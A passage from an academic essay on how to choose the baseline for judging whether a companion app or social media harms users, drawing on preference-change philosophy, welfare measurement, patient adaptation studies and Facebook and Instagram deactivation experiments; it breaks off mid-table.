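The never-user's score of 7 is less definite than it looks. Suppose that without the app, Hanna would have been equally likely to join the choir and score 7 or to stay in watching television and score 5. The app then leaves her 1 point better off than in one life she might have had and 3 points better off than in the other. The average is +2, but neither life is the one she would have had. Wingårdh (2026) argues in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* that in most standard cases of harm, it is neither true that the victim would otherwise have been better off nor true that he wouldn't have been. Peet and Pitcovski (2022) argue in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value* that if physical processes are a matter of chance,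 almost any event counts as anything from terribly harmful to highly beneficial, unless one may ignore very unlikely outcomes. This matters less to someone deciding whether to install an app, who has to go by what is likely anyway, than to a user who wants to know how the app affected her.

The better-designed version needs a limit, because one can always imagine a better app. McMahan makes a similar point against Thomas Nagel, who measured the loss in death against all the further life one could imagine. One can imagine dreadful lives just as easily, so being imaginable isn't enough to make a life the right comparison. A designer might reasonably count only versions that the company could have built at the time for similar money, such as one that closes at ten and sometimes asks Hanna whether she has seen anyone that week. The comparison might also be with what the company ought to have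 built. *Compensating beneficiaries* argues that people whose rescuers injure them can be owed compensation even though the rescue left them better off, and that the right comparison is sometimes with what someone should have done. Likewise, Hanna could have a complaint about an app that rescued her from loneliness if it needlessly kept her up at night. Whether the missing point is a harm or a failure to benefit is the same dispute as the one about Robin's golf clubs.

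Hanna can't bring about the last baseline by herself. Her colleagues would still be talking to their characters in the evenings if she alone had never installed the app, or if an experiment removed it from a few scattered users. Only something like a law could change that, and lawmakers would have to add up the effects on everyone. They would also have to distinguish refusing to allow a technology from banning one that people already use, because a ban won't reopen any choirs that have closed in the meantime.

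### Why quitting does not bring back the never-user

The never-user scores 7 and Hanna scores 5 if she stops now, although neither has the app. They differ because Hanna has used it for a year. She still reaches for her phone at nine out of habit, and she misses the character. She also lacks what the never-user gained that year, including two friends among the altos and the ability to sight-read.

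Preferences formed during use tend to stay as well. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that acting on a preference can change it. After choosing between two things, people often come to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less, mostly when their original preference was weak or uncertain. People also persist with failing courses of action because they have already invested in them, even when stopping would be best. Both effects could apply to Hanna, who was unsure about choirs when she arrived and has since spent hundreds of evenings on something else. The cited research is about choices and investments in general, so it makes a lasting effect plausible but doesn't show how large it would be for an app.

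She is therefore 3 points better off using the app than she would be if she quit, but only 1 point better off than if she had never started. The other 2 points are the amount by which a year of use has lowered the welfare she would have after quitting. Researchers who ask current users to stop are estimating the 3-point difference. Treating it as the benefit of having had the app would, in this example, overstate that benefit threefold.

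This comparison also favours products that are painful to leave. Suppose the company makes the character plead with Hanna whenever she opens the settings, and she would feel guilty for months if she deleted it. Quitting now scores 3 instead of 5, so the app's advantage rises from 3 to 5, even though Hanna's life with it is no better.

Starting can be a mistake even when quitting would make things worse for a while. If the never-user's score is 9 instead, using the app leaves Hanna one point worse off each year than if she had never started. Her first year after quitting still scores 5. If she has fully recovered by the second year, quitting loses her 3 points in the first year and gains her 1 in each year after that, so she breaks even after four years. Quitting is therefore worse for her over one year but better over ten. If she never fully recovers, it may be best for her to keep using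 the app, even though installing it was a mistake.

The effects that last after a user quits can also be good. Someone who has learned Spanish from an app keeps the Spanish when he deletes the app. His welfare might be 6 if he had never used it, 7 if he keeps repeating the same lessons, and 8 if he stops now and talks to people. The app has benefited him compared with never starting, but he would now be better off stopping than continuing.

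### Whether natural development is a neutral baseline

If the never-user were the real Hanna, whose preferences were developing naturally until the app interfered, her preferences would count for more than the user's in judging which life was better.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe a toy model of this kind, in which an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In what they call his "natural" state, Bob never wants to see them, and in his influenced state he always does. Most people will side with the natural Bob. But Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can fit a story in which the influence may seem desirable. For example, Bob might have grown up among people who distrust all doctors, and the system might be able to show him sound medical advice. Left alone, he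 never wants to see it, but once he has seen it he wants to keep seeing it. Few people would then defer to his natural preference. In the model, Bob also returns to his natural state whenever the system does nothing, which makes inaction look like a safe reference point, but Hanna has no such state to return to.

The user's preferences weren't free of outside influence before the app either. Kanwal and Tran describe how preferences change with age and circumstances, and how peers, tools and institutions shape them. Adolescents are especially sensitive to what their friends think, older people give more weight to close relationships, and schools set out to teach children to value fairness. The version of the user who never used the app may love singing because of a music teacher, and may have joined the choir because a colleague kept asking her. Without the app she would have been under other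 influences, perhaps including another company's app.

One could try to remove those influences too, but it is hard to know where to stop. *Where's the Harm in Dying?* explains that McMahan faces the same problem with over-determined deaths. If one imagines away a murderer, and then the hit men who would have killed the victim later that day, one must decide whether to imagine away the bus that would have hit him the following week. Applied to preferences, this process ends with a Hanna whom no teacher, friend or parent ever influenced, and there is no reason to think she would want anything in particular.

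A more modest idea is to remove only the app and hold everything outside its influence constant, as Immerman recommends. This is a good way to define the never-user, and it isolates the difference the app made. But it doesn't give the never-user's preferences special authority, since the remaining influences on her might be worse than the app. Without her character to talk to, Hanna might have spent her evenings with a colleague who taught her to gamble.

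A critic who thinks the app corrupted Hanna's preferences therefore needs a distinction like the one Franklin and colleagues draw between manipulation and permissible change. That distinction would apply equally to a colleague who got her to join the choir by lying about how few singers it had.

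## What welfare measures record after preferences have changed

To get real scores for Hanna's life, researchers would have to decide what to ask her or observe. They could use several measures, and on nearly all of them a change in her preferences can change the score even if the rest of her life stays the same.

### Asking people how they are

A life-satisfaction question asks a person to judge her life as a whole, often from 0 to 10. It suits the desire theories that count only desires about one's whole life. Hanna's answer depends on how her life is going and on what she wants from it. If she stops minding that she knows few people in the city, her answer can rise from 6 to 8 even if she has met no one new.

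Momentary affect is how good or bad a person feels at a particular moment. Researchers prompt people at random times of day and average their answers, which is the natural measure for a hedonist. Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, explain its appeal when preferences change. An addict chooses the drug, so a measure based on choice counts it as good for him, but his average mood can show that he is worse off than someone who isn't addicted. A change of taste can affect moods too, however. Someone who becomes a wine connoisseur may enjoy an ordinary glass less than she did as a novice, so her average can fall although she drinks the same wine. A hedonist has to call this a loss unless the best bottles make up for it, but Loewenstein and Ubel suspect that most connoisseurs wouldn't want to become novices again.

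A product rating covers only one part of a user's life. Marek might give his video app three stars in autumn and five in spring because he has come to like furniture clips, even if the clips are no better. At most, his rating shows how well the app satisfies his desires about the app, and he can be delighted with it even if it makes him sleep badly. Ratings also tend to come from people who still use the app, since those who disliked it have often deleted it.

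### Watching what people choose

*It's Time to Rethink the Assumptions That Guide the Design of Tech Platforms* (Sgarro and Ramachandran, 2025) argues that technology companies' engagement metrics, such as time spent watching videos, rely on the economic theory of revealed preference, which infers people's welfare from their choices.

If Marek's viewing rises from twenty minutes a day to an hour, the metric records the same gain whether he has found a lasting interest, formed a habit he dislikes, or lost the friend he used to ring at that time. Sgarro and Ramachandran add that companies work to make their platforms engaging, and so help form the preferences that the metrics then count.

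Choices also show only how a person ranks the options. If Marek used to choose football and now chooses furniture, his ranking has reversed, but his choices don't show whether he gets more out of furniture now than he once got out of football.

### Putting a price on it

Questions about money can show how strong a preference is. Willingness to pay is the most a person would give for something, and willingness to accept is the smallest payment for which she would give it up. Economists have used such questions to value access to Facebook. Both amounts fit a desire theory of welfare, and both rise if Hanna comes to want the app more.

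When the amounts are small and preferences are stable, what a person would accept to give something up should be almost equal to what she would pay to get it. Suppose Hanna has €2,000 a month to spend, and having the app is worth as much to her as having 1 per cent more to spend. She would then give it up for €20. If she didn't have it, she would pay up to €19.80, because 1 per cent more than the remaining €1,980.20 is €2,000. The gap is wider for things that matter more. If the app were worth as much as 50 per cent more spending, she would want €1,000 to give it up but pay only €667 to get it, because paying would leave her with €1,333, and 50 per cent of that is €667.

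If Hanna would pay €20 for the app but wants €60 to give it up, her budget explains almost none of the difference. One explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. She may also dislike the idea of selling a companion and name a high price in protest. Either explanation could hold even if the app is not worth three times as much to her life once she has it.

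A change in preferences adds another possible valuation. Before Hanna knew the character, she might have paid only €5 a month for the app. If a million users were like her, the app would be valued at €5 million, €20 million or €60 million a month, depending on when and how researchers asked. Researchers get the €60 figure by asking about quitting, so it doesn't measure what the app has added to her life since she started using it.

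A larger survey would estimate each amount more precisely but would not show which to use. Menzel (2021), in *How Should Willingness-to-Pay Values of Quality-Adjusted Life-Years Be Updated*, argues that it is justified to use willingness to pay to limit health spending when the figures incorporate the preferences of the people whose treatment is at stake. But if a product has changed those people's preferences, someone still has to decide whether the earlier or the later ones should count.

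### Looking at the life itself

Researchers can also record a person's functionings and capabilities without asking whether she likes them. Functionings are what she actually does or is, such as sleeping enough or seeing friends, and capabilities are what she is able to do or be. Indicators of both suit objective list theories and the capability approach.

A functioning indicator can still change with a person's tastes. If Hanna loses interest in singing, she spends fewer evenings in company, although every choir in the city would still accept her. A capability indicator would not change, because she could still go. But it is hard to observe what a person could do. Reluctance can also turn into inability. If a room full of strangers now frightens Hanna too much to go in, it is no longer clear that she has the opportunity.

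### Four ways to end up with the same rating

Suppose someone's satisfaction rating drops after a misfortune and is back at its old level a year later, though the misfortune remains. The rating alone doesn't show which of four things happened.

Her feelings may have returned to their usual level. Frederick and Loewenstein (1999) define hedonic adaptation as a reduction in the affective intensity of favourable and unfavourable circumstances. If her feelings have adapted in this way, she does feel better, and the rating records this correctly.

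She may instead have changed how she uses the scale, which is called a response shift. Perhaps she used to reserve 10 for a perfect life and now gives it to a very good one. Loewenstein and Ubel report evidence of this in older people, who understand "perfect health" differently from younger people and so report less decline than they would if they used the term as younger people do.

Third, she may now compare herself with different people. A patient who once measured herself against her colleagues may now measure herself against others on the ward. She can understand the numbers as before and still judge her life more favourably. In practice, this is hard to tell apart from a response shift unless the question specifies whom she should compare herself with.

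Finally, her values may have changed, so that she cares less about what she lost or more about what she still has.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability* (2016) explains why theories of welfare disagree about which of these changes are improvements. A hedonist can count getting used to something unpleasant as a real gain, and a desire theorist can count adopting goals that are easier to satisfy as one. On an objective list theory, neither change necessarily improves welfare, but learning new skills might.

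A person's rating of their life can stay at 7 through either a response shift or a change of values. Suppose Marek judges his life by his friendships and his entertainment, each scored from 0 to 10. Last year his friendships were at 8 and his entertainment at 4. He gave friendships three quarters of the weight and entertainment one quarter, so he rated his life 6 + 1 = 7. This year he sees less of his friends and has better things to watch, so his friendships are at 4 and his entertainment at 8.

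If his values have stayed the same, his life is now worth 3 + 2 = 5 by those values. But if he has also started adding 2 to every rating, he answers 7. If he instead uses the scale as before but now gives three quarters of the weight to entertainment, his life is worth 1 + 6 = 7 by his new values, and he again answers 7.

A retrospective or "then" rating asks him to score last year's life again today. His answer separates the two cases:

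| What changed | Rating last year | Rating now | Last year's life, rated now | Now minus "then" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How he uses the scale | 7 | 7 | 9 | −2 |
| What he values | 7 | 7 | 5 | +2 |

In the case of response shift, subtracting the "then" rating correctly recovers the fall from 7 to 5. In the case of changed values, it gives a gain of 2 points by this year's values, although Marek has lost 2 points by last year's. A researcher who routinely subtracts "then" ratings therefore judges the change by the later preferences, perhaps without noticing.

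### What dialysis patients feel

Illness is the best-studied test of these measures, because the condition often stays the same while the patient changes. In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) studied 49 people with kidney failure who had their blood filtered by a machine three times a week, for about three hours each time. The researchers matched each patient with a healthy person of the same sex and race and of similar age and education. For a week, everyone carried a handheld computer that beeped at random times, for most of them once in every 90 minutes of the day, and prompted them to rate their mood from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant).

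| Average mood, −2 to 2 | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Measured during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Recalled at the end of the week | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Imagining life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagining never having had kidney disease | 1.16 | not asked |

The measured difference of 0.13 could easily be due to chance. The study could reliably detect a difference of 0.23, so it could have missed a small loss but not the misery that healthy people imagined. Patients also acknowledged that they were ill, rating their health at 3.8 on average on a scale from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor), against 2.2 for the healthy group.

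Only 35 per cent of the eligible patients agreed to take part, and those who did might have been unusually cheerful. But Riis and colleagues also gave a short questionnaire to patients who had declined, and their average mood was 0.74. The comparison also uses healthy people to estimate how the patients would have felt without kidney disease, and the two groups may have differed before the patients became ill.

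The patients guessed 1.16 for the life they would have had without the illness, well above what the healthy people actually felt. Riis and colleagues suggest that patients may have imagined the pleasure of getting well rather than the ordinary moods of someone who was never ill. Most of the patients had presumably been healthy once, yet they still seem to have overrated health. Hanna never lived the year she rated 3, so her guess deserves at least as much caution, although she may have guessed too low.

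Dialysis patients also differ from Hanna because they still want what they lost. Loewenstein and Ubel cite research from 1976 in which many patients would have given up more than half of their remaining years to have normal kidneys. Their feelings adapted while their preference for health remained, so the study is good evidence about fading distress but much weaker evidence about people whose values have changed.

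People in a normal mood may give up so much because they expect health to make them much happier than it would, as the guess of 1.16 suggests. Loewenstein and Ubel think instead that people care about things that mood doesn't capture, such as the range of activities open to them. In an experiment they describe, some participants thought about how their feelings about past events had faded before considering paraplegia, a colostomy, an amputation or chronic pain. In earlier work, the same exercise had raised people's estimates of quality of life with a disability. But it had no significant effect on how much life participants would give up, or what risk of death they would accept, to avoid any of the four conditions. This fits the view that people care about more than mood, though these participants were imagining the conditions.

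Adaptation also has limits. Peeters and Smith followed 55 people with new colostomies for seven months and found that patients expected to improve more than they did. Pain may be a complete exception. Patients usually rate their own condition higher than other people do, but Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005) found in *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy* that pain patients rated pain lower than non-patients did.

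### Current and former colostomy patients

A colostomy is an opening in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag. Surgeons can sometimes reverse it, so some people have lived with one and then without it. These people come as close as patients can to judging both conditions from experience.

Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006), in *Misremembering colostomies*, surveyed 95 current patients, 100 former patients and 567 members of the public. The comparison used a time trade-off, which asks how much of their remaining life people would give up to live the rest without the condition. Jeong and Cairns (2016), in *Systematic review of health state utility values for economic evaluation*, list the results, in which 1 stands for full health:

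| Who valued life with a colostomy | Value | Years given up out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Current patients | 0.84 | 1.6 |
| Former patients | 0.64 | 3.6 |
| Members of the public | 0.63 | 3.7 |

The former patients had lived with a colostomy, yet they valued it almost exactly as the public did.

On one reading, current patients are the best judges of life with a colostomy. The public's answers are easy to discount because people who imagine a disability mostly imagine the start of it. Kahneman (2008) argues that researchers who ask sighted people about blindness are measuring fear. Former patients' answers are harder to discount, but Menzel (2020), in *Bias adjustment and the nature of health-state utility*, gives two reasons to doubt them. Former patients may forget how well they had adapted to the colostomy because they are relieved to be rid of it. They also decided to have the operation,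 and people like to think that they decided well. Current patients have been healthy too, so both groups have known both conditions, and Menzel sees no good reason to assume that the later judgement is better.

On the other reading, adaptation hides a loss that people see once they have recovered. Eyal (2020), in *Measuring Health-State Utility via Cured Patients*, asks why people who come off dialysis suddenly think so badly of it if it was so good. *In the Literature* (2005) makes a related objection to Menzel's earlier view that the outcome that matters is how content patients are with their health. Patients' reference points are flexible, so their contentment may not follow their health.

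A second colostomy study complicates both readings. In *Happily Hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues followed 107 patients for six months after surgery and found that those with permanent colostomies adapted better than those whose colostomies might be reversed. They had predicted this, reasoning that hope of recovery hinders adaptation. The former patients in the 2006 survey had all had reversible colostomies, so they may have had a worse time than the current patients and remembered it accurately. If so, part of the gap between 0.84 and 0.64 reflects a real difference between the two groups' experiences.

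The time trade-off is also ambiguous. Someone who refuses to give up any time may think the colostomy is no trouble, or may hate it but think every year of life is precious. Menzel argues that we can't interpret the ratings without knowing which of these views the raters hold.

Eyal proposes dividing current patients' ratings by the ratio of their ratings to those of former patients, which here is 0.84 / 0.64, or about 1.3. He would extend the correction to similar conditions that nobody recovers from, so that a rating of 0.80 would become about 0.61. Menzel objects that people with such a condition will probably never become former patients, and asks why the ratings of nonexistent people should override theirs. Mosquera (2021) adds that the formula has counterintuitive results.

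A Hanna who never used the app is nonexistent in the same sense. People who have deleted the app are like former patients, so surveying them wouldn't show how she would have answered.

### What each correction assumes

Anchoring vignettes are a common way to correct for response shift. Respondents rate short descriptions of invented people on the same scale they use for their own lives. Suppose one description is of Ana, who sees one friend a month, and Marek rated her life 4 last year and 6 this year. The description hasn't changed, so the researcher concludes that Marek's ratings have become 2 points more generous and subtracts 2 from this year's rating of his own life.

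This works only if Marek reads the description the same way each time and uses the scale for Ana as he does for himself, and neither is certain. *It must be awful for them* reports that how sharply raters distinguish milder from more severe conditions depends on how their own health compares with those conditions. The method also assumes that Marek's values haven't changed. If he has come to care less about friends, Ana's life really does look better to him, and subtracting 2 treats his new values as an error in using the scale.

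Loewenstein and Ubel describe a similar check on people with diabetes or emphysema. Before rating the illness, patients and non-patients rated 26 other circumstances, including dandruff, an unpleasant boss and quadriplegia. The two groups used the scale in much the same way. Patients also ranked their own illness as less severe, relative to the other circumstances, than non-patients did. Adding a few points to every rating would leave the ranking unchanged, so that kind of response shift can't explain the result, but a change of values could.

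"Then" ratings also assume that people remember their past accurately. Participants in the dialysis study had to remember only seven days, yet healthy people recalled their week as 0.60 when it had been measured at 0.83, while patients recalled theirs accurately. A correction that relies on recall could therefore create a difference between two groups where none existed.

Experience sampling, which the dialysis study used, largely avoids this problem because it asks people about the present. It still depends on people meaning the same thing by "very pleasant". Riis and colleagues concede that patients' standards may have dropped, but doubt it, because in other work the gap between patients and non-patients was larger when the scale had clearly defined points. Random prompts can also miss rare but important experiences. A mother whose child died years ago may have a normal average mood but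 brief spikes of grief that the prompts seldom catch.

Patients might also give cheerful answers to please their doctors. Loewenstein and Ubel tested this by telephoning people with Parkinson's disease. The callers told half of them that the call came from their clinic, and the other half that it came from university researchers surveying the area. Both groups reported the same life satisfaction, so a wish to please the clinic probably doesn't explain the high scores.

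At best, these methods measure a person's current feelings and judgments with less error from memory or the scale. None of them restores her earlier preferences.

### Whose list of indicators

Objective indicators don't depend on how people use a scale. Hanna's hours of sleep are the same whatever she means by 8. But somebody has to choose the indicators, and critics can object that this imposes the evaluator's values. A researcher who counts evenings spent with other people has decided that they are worth more than evenings with a character, and Hanna disputes that. Barnes makes this kind of objection to treating a physical disability as the lack of a basic good.

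One reply is to describe the items more broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Adrienne Asch, who wrote about disability and bioethics and thought critics confuse an activity with its purpose. People value walking largely as a way of getting around, and a wheelchair does that too. Similarly, the indicator for Hanna could be whether she has someone to confide in. But then the researcher has to decide whether a character counts as someone, and data on Hanna's evenings can't settle that. She has lost little if it does, but she may have lost a great deal if it doesn't.

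Another reply is to let the people affected choose the list. Sgarro and Ramachandran want people to deliberate about which capabilities matter online. Loewenstein and Ubel recommend bringing together a random sample of the population, giving them the research on how people actually feel in various circumstances, and letting them weigh it against everything else they care about. This takes the choice away from the researcher. But if most participants have used such apps for years, the apps may have shaped their preferences too, and a group that met ten years earlier might have drawn up a different list.

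Defenders of objective indicators can also point out that the other measures contain value judgements. Researchers who report only life satisfaction or only viewing time have decided that satisfaction or choices are what matter. This is true, but it doesn't fully answer Hanna, because a satisfaction survey uses her own verdict on her life, while a researcher who uses objective indicators may overrule it. Researchers can reduce the problem by reporting the results side by side instead of adding them up. For example, they might report that Hanna rates her life 8, sleeps an hour less than she did and sees two fewer people a week. She and her sister could then agree on all three figures and still disagree about whether Hanna is better off.

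## Experiments that remove or introduce social media

Researchers can't observe Hanna both with and without social media, but they can pay randomly chosen people to leave a platform and compare them with people who stay. Economists have done this with tens of thousands of Facebook and Instagram users. A few studies instead follow people who had never used Facebook when it became available to them, which comes closer to showing how someone who never used it would have fared.

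### Four weeks without Facebook

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) recruited American Facebook users with an advertisement for a study about internet browsing. In October 2018, 2,743 people who used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day named the smallest payment they would accept to deactivate their accounts for four weeks.

The procedure gave participants a reason to answer honestly. A computer had already picked an offer, which they couldn't see. Those who asked for less than the offer left Facebook and received the full offer, while those who asked for more stayed and received nothing. Asking for too much therefore couldn't raise the payment but could make them miss an offer they would have accepted, and asking for too little could mean leaving for less than Facebook was worth to them.

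Almost every offer was either $102 or nothing. Among the 61 per cent of participants who asked for less than $102, chance therefore decided who left. The offer was $102 for 580 of them and nothing for the other 1,081. Those who left could still use Messenger, but their accounts were inactive on 90 per cent of the researchers' checks.

| Outcome | Effect of leaving (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
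| Time with friends and family | +0.16 |
| Time watching television alone | +0.17 |
| News knowledge | −0.19 |
| Political polarisation | −0.16 |
| Subjective well-being | +0.09 |
| Facebook use after the experiment | −0.61 |

A standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another. A gain of 0.09 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile.

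Leaving the platform freed about an hour a day. Participants said they spent more time offline, both alone and with other people, and less on other social media. But they didn't list more friends they had met in the past week. They spent 15 per cent less time on the news and did slightly worse on a news quiz. The average Democrat and the average Republican moved about 8 per cent closer together on political issues, but there was no clear change in how they felt about each other's parties or in whether they voted.

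Leaving Facebook for a month raised life satisfaction by 0.12 standard deviations and lowered anxiety and depression by about 0.1 each. Happiness rose by 0.12 points on a scale from 1 to 7, on which the people who stayed averaged 4.47. These were ratings of the past four weeks. When daily text messages asked people how they felt at that moment, their answers improved too little to rule out chance. A response shift could therefore account for some of the gain, if a month away changed what people meant by "satisfied". Comparing heavy and light users would have suggested a much larger effect, of 0.23 standard deviations, perhaps because unhappy people spend more time on Facebook.

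Quitting made the average participant feel a little better, whereas it made Hanna worse off in her invented scores. The effect varied a good deal between people. One went back to playing the piano, which they had done daily before their phone took up the time. Another, who spent a lot of time alone and socialised mainly through Facebook, felt cut off. Still, people who started out less happy and with less of an offline social life tended to gain more from quitting.

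The comparison leaves out the 39 per cent of participants who wanted $102 or more to leave Facebook, and they may be the people whose preferences Facebook has changed most. Among those who asked for less than $102, the benefits of leaving didn't vary systematically with the amount they asked for. This gives some reason to think the results extend to people who wanted $102 or more, but it is a weak basis for predicting the effect on someone who wanted $500.

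### The price of another month

About 80 per cent of the leavers said deactivation had been good for them. A month after the experiment ended, they reported using the Facebook app 12 minutes a day less than the stayers, a difference of 23 per cent. But most participants were estimating their own use. Among iPhone users who copied the figure from their phone's settings, the difference was 8 per cent and could easily have been due to chance. Nine weeks after the experiment, 5 per cent of the leavers still had inactive accounts, compared with 2.5 per cent of the stayers.

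Allcott and colleagues also tested whether a month away from Facebook changes how much people value it. Participants named a price for staying off Facebook during weeks five to eight, first at the start, just after learning their offer, and again four weeks later. The price rose among people who had stayed on Facebook, partly because some hadn't thought about Thanksgiving, and fell among those who had left. The two changes differed by $14 if answers above $170 count as $170, and by $18 with a cap of $1,000. Either figure is about 14 per cent of what those who left had originally asked.

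The fall matters because economists use such prices to calculate how much a free product benefits people. After reweighting the sample to resemble American Facebook users, Allcott and colleagues found an average price of $180 for the first four weeks without Facebook, or $31 billion across 172 million users. But if people want Facebook partly because they used it last month, some of the $31 billion reflects a desire that Facebook created. Subtracting 14 per cent would still leave about $27 billion.

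The price may have fallen because people's beliefs changed or because their preferences did. Someone who left Facebook for the month may have wanted the same things all along and learned that evenings without it were better than she expected. She may also have come to like Facebook less as she lost the habit, which would be a change in preferences. She might not have foreseen this because of projection bias, the tendency to assume that one's future tastes will be like one's present ones.

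There are also more mundane explanations. By the fifth week, a leaver might have found other ways to hear from her relatives, making Facebook less useful to her even though she wanted the same things. She might also have justified leaving by telling herself that she didn't miss much. The $102 offer also seems to have raised the price that leavers first named for weeks five to eight. If its influence had worn off by the time they answered again, the true effect of leaving was smaller than 14 per cent.

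The 14 per cent could also understate how much preferences changed, because it reflects only unexpected changes. Someone who expected to like Facebook less later would have named a low price at the start and had no reason to lower it. Four weeks may also be too short to undo the effects of ten years of use.

Sunstein (2026), in *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*, a chapter of the World Happiness Report, asks why people who had become happier during a month off Facebook still demanded a substantial payment to stay off it for another. Sunstein suggests that they may have adjusted their earlier figure only a little, may not have connected their better mood with leaving Facebook, or may not have wanted to be off it while others stayed on. They may also have cared about things besides their mood, such as political knowledge and contact with their families.

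The leavers knew less about the news, which gives this last explanation some support. If it is right, the price and the well-being score are consistent, because people can reasonably pay for something that makes them a little more anxious. A hedonist would then judge their welfare by their mood, while a desire theorist would judge it by the price.

People's answers about money also depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. In a national survey that Sunstein reports, the median Facebook user would pay $5 a month to use the site but wanted $99 to stop. That gap is much larger than in many experiments with other goods, where people ask for about twice as much to give something up as they would pay to get it. Sunstein suspects that some users wouldn't pay because they consider their time on Facebook wasted, while others are protesting at being charged for something that has always been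 free. Under either explanation, $5 is a poor estimate of what Facebook adds to their lives. The $99 figure is also a poor estimate if people weren't thinking about what else they could do with the money.

### A larger trial before the 2020 election

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial, run before the 2020 US presidential election. Researchers at Meta, which owns both platforms, took part, but the independent academics had the final say over the analysis and the text.

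The main sample had 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. A randomly chosen 27 per cent of them could earn $150 by leaving their platform for six weeks. The rest could earn $25 by leaving for one week. Both groups left for the first week, so the trial measures the effect of staying off for five more weeks.

Leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. After the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes, the Instagram result no longer met the threshold they had set in advance. The Facebook gain would move someone from the 50th percentile to the 52.4th. Psychological interventions such as mindfulness training improve well-being by an average of 0.27 standard deviations, so leaving Facebook had about 22 per cent of that effect and leaving Instagram about 15 per cent.

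These results show an effect in the same direction as the 2018 trial but suggest that it is smaller. Allcott and colleagues compare them with seven earlier trials, including the 2018 one, in which people gave up social media for at least a week. The weighted average of the seven estimates is 0.11. The smallest, 0.02, came from a trial of 151 people and the largest, 0.47, from a trial of 140, so trials of that size can't measure the effect precisely.

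In 2018, people who left Facebook reported spending less time on other social media. The larger trial in 2020 measured this more precisely, because some participants let the researchers track which apps they used. People who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it but only 9 fewer minutes on their phone's apps overall, so about three quarters of the time went to other apps. People who left Instagram freed 20 minutes a day and spent essentially all of it on other apps. The Instagram result therefore compares Instagram with TikTok, YouTube and web browsing rather than with time offline. If other apps have similar effects on mood, giving up all of them might help more.

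The gain from leaving Instagram was largest among women aged 18 to 24, at 0.111 standard deviations, while the gain from leaving Facebook was larger among people over 35. The researchers hadn't planned these comparisons, so the differences need confirmation. Fewer than 1 per cent of the people Meta invited completed the experiment, and everyone in it had agreed to leave for $25 a week, which someone who depends heavily on a platform may be unwilling to do.

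### People who had not used Facebook before

Both trials estimate what happens if a user quits, which is only one baseline for judging a technology. Her welfare is U if she keeps using the platform, Q if she quits, and would be N if she had never started. A removal experiment measures Q − U, and an experiment that introduces the platform to new people measures U − N. The sum of these is Q − N, the lasting effect of having used the platform, which for Hanna is a loss of 2 points.

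Removing a platform therefore exactly reverses the effect of introducing it only if having used it makes no lasting difference. To estimate Q − N, researchers would need both experiments in similar people, with the same measure of welfare and the same assumption about what everyone else is doing.

Theocharis and Lowe (2016), in *Does Facebook increase political participation?*, recruited young people in Greece who had no Facebook account and randomly assigned some of them to open one and keep it for a year. After six months, those with accounts reported less political and civic participation, both online and offline. The Americans who left Facebook in the 2018 experiment showed no clear change in their turnout or in their interest in petitions and campaigns, although they should have become more politically active if quitting simply reversed the effect of joining. The two experiments differ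 too much in country and measures to conclude that Facebook's effect lasts after people quit.

The Greek participants are much closer to never-users than anyone in the American trials, but they were unusual in not having joined when many of their contemporaries had. The trial was also small, with 197 people in the main analysis according to Allcott and colleagues, and it measured participation rather than welfare. A similar trial could ask people, before they open an account, how they would feel about becoming someone who spends an hour a day on Facebook. Their answers would come from people whose preferences the product hadn't yet affected, though they wouldn't show what the same people would say after another year without an account.

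Facebook reached American colleges at different times in 2004 and 2005, and Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin used this staggered arrival to estimate its effect on mental health. A study of this kind compares how students' mental health changes at colleges that have just got Facebook with how it changes at colleges that don't have it yet. The comparison works if mental health at both groups of colleges would otherwise have followed the same trend. Researchers have to assume this, because Facebook wasn't assigned to colleges at random.

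Braghieri, Levy and Makarin found that access to Facebook worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, according to Allcott and colleagues. Leaving Facebook led to improvements of similar size, 0.09 in 2018 and 0.060 in 2020. On these figures, Q − N would be about zero, so people who quit would end up about as well off as people who never joined. But the studies are more than a decade apart and used different measures. In 2004 Facebook had no news feed and less than a hundredth of its later users, and the study of its arrival covers only college students.

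The study compares students who had Facebook with students at colleges that didn't have it yet. The students without it had no Facebook habits to break, and their friends weren't using it either. They are therefore closer to never-users than people who have just quit, but they differ slightly from Hanna's never-user, who does without the app while her colleagues still have it. An index of mental health also can't show whether the students came to want different things from an evening. Researchers can't repeat the study, because every American college now has access to Facebook.

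### Wanting a platform and wishing that nobody had it

A student who quits TikTok may miss the jokes other students are sharing, but not if the whole campus quits too. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked active users of TikTok or Instagram to put a price on deactivating their accounts for four weeks in three situations, with real money at stake. In the two situations that involved other students, the researchers said the deactivation would go ahead if they could recruit two thirds of the students at the participant's university.

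If everyone else stayed, students wanted an average of $55 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram. If the other participants at their university had been paid to leave too, they wanted $39 and $37. They were willing to pay an average of $24 to have all the participants, themselves included, leave TikTok together, and $6 for Instagram. About 60 per cent of the TikTok users and 46 per cent of the Instagram users would pay something for this.

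From these averages, one can work out roughly how students value four situations, counting the one in which everyone is off the platform as zero:

| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The student is on, the others are off | +$39 | +$37 |
| Everyone is off | $0 | $0 |
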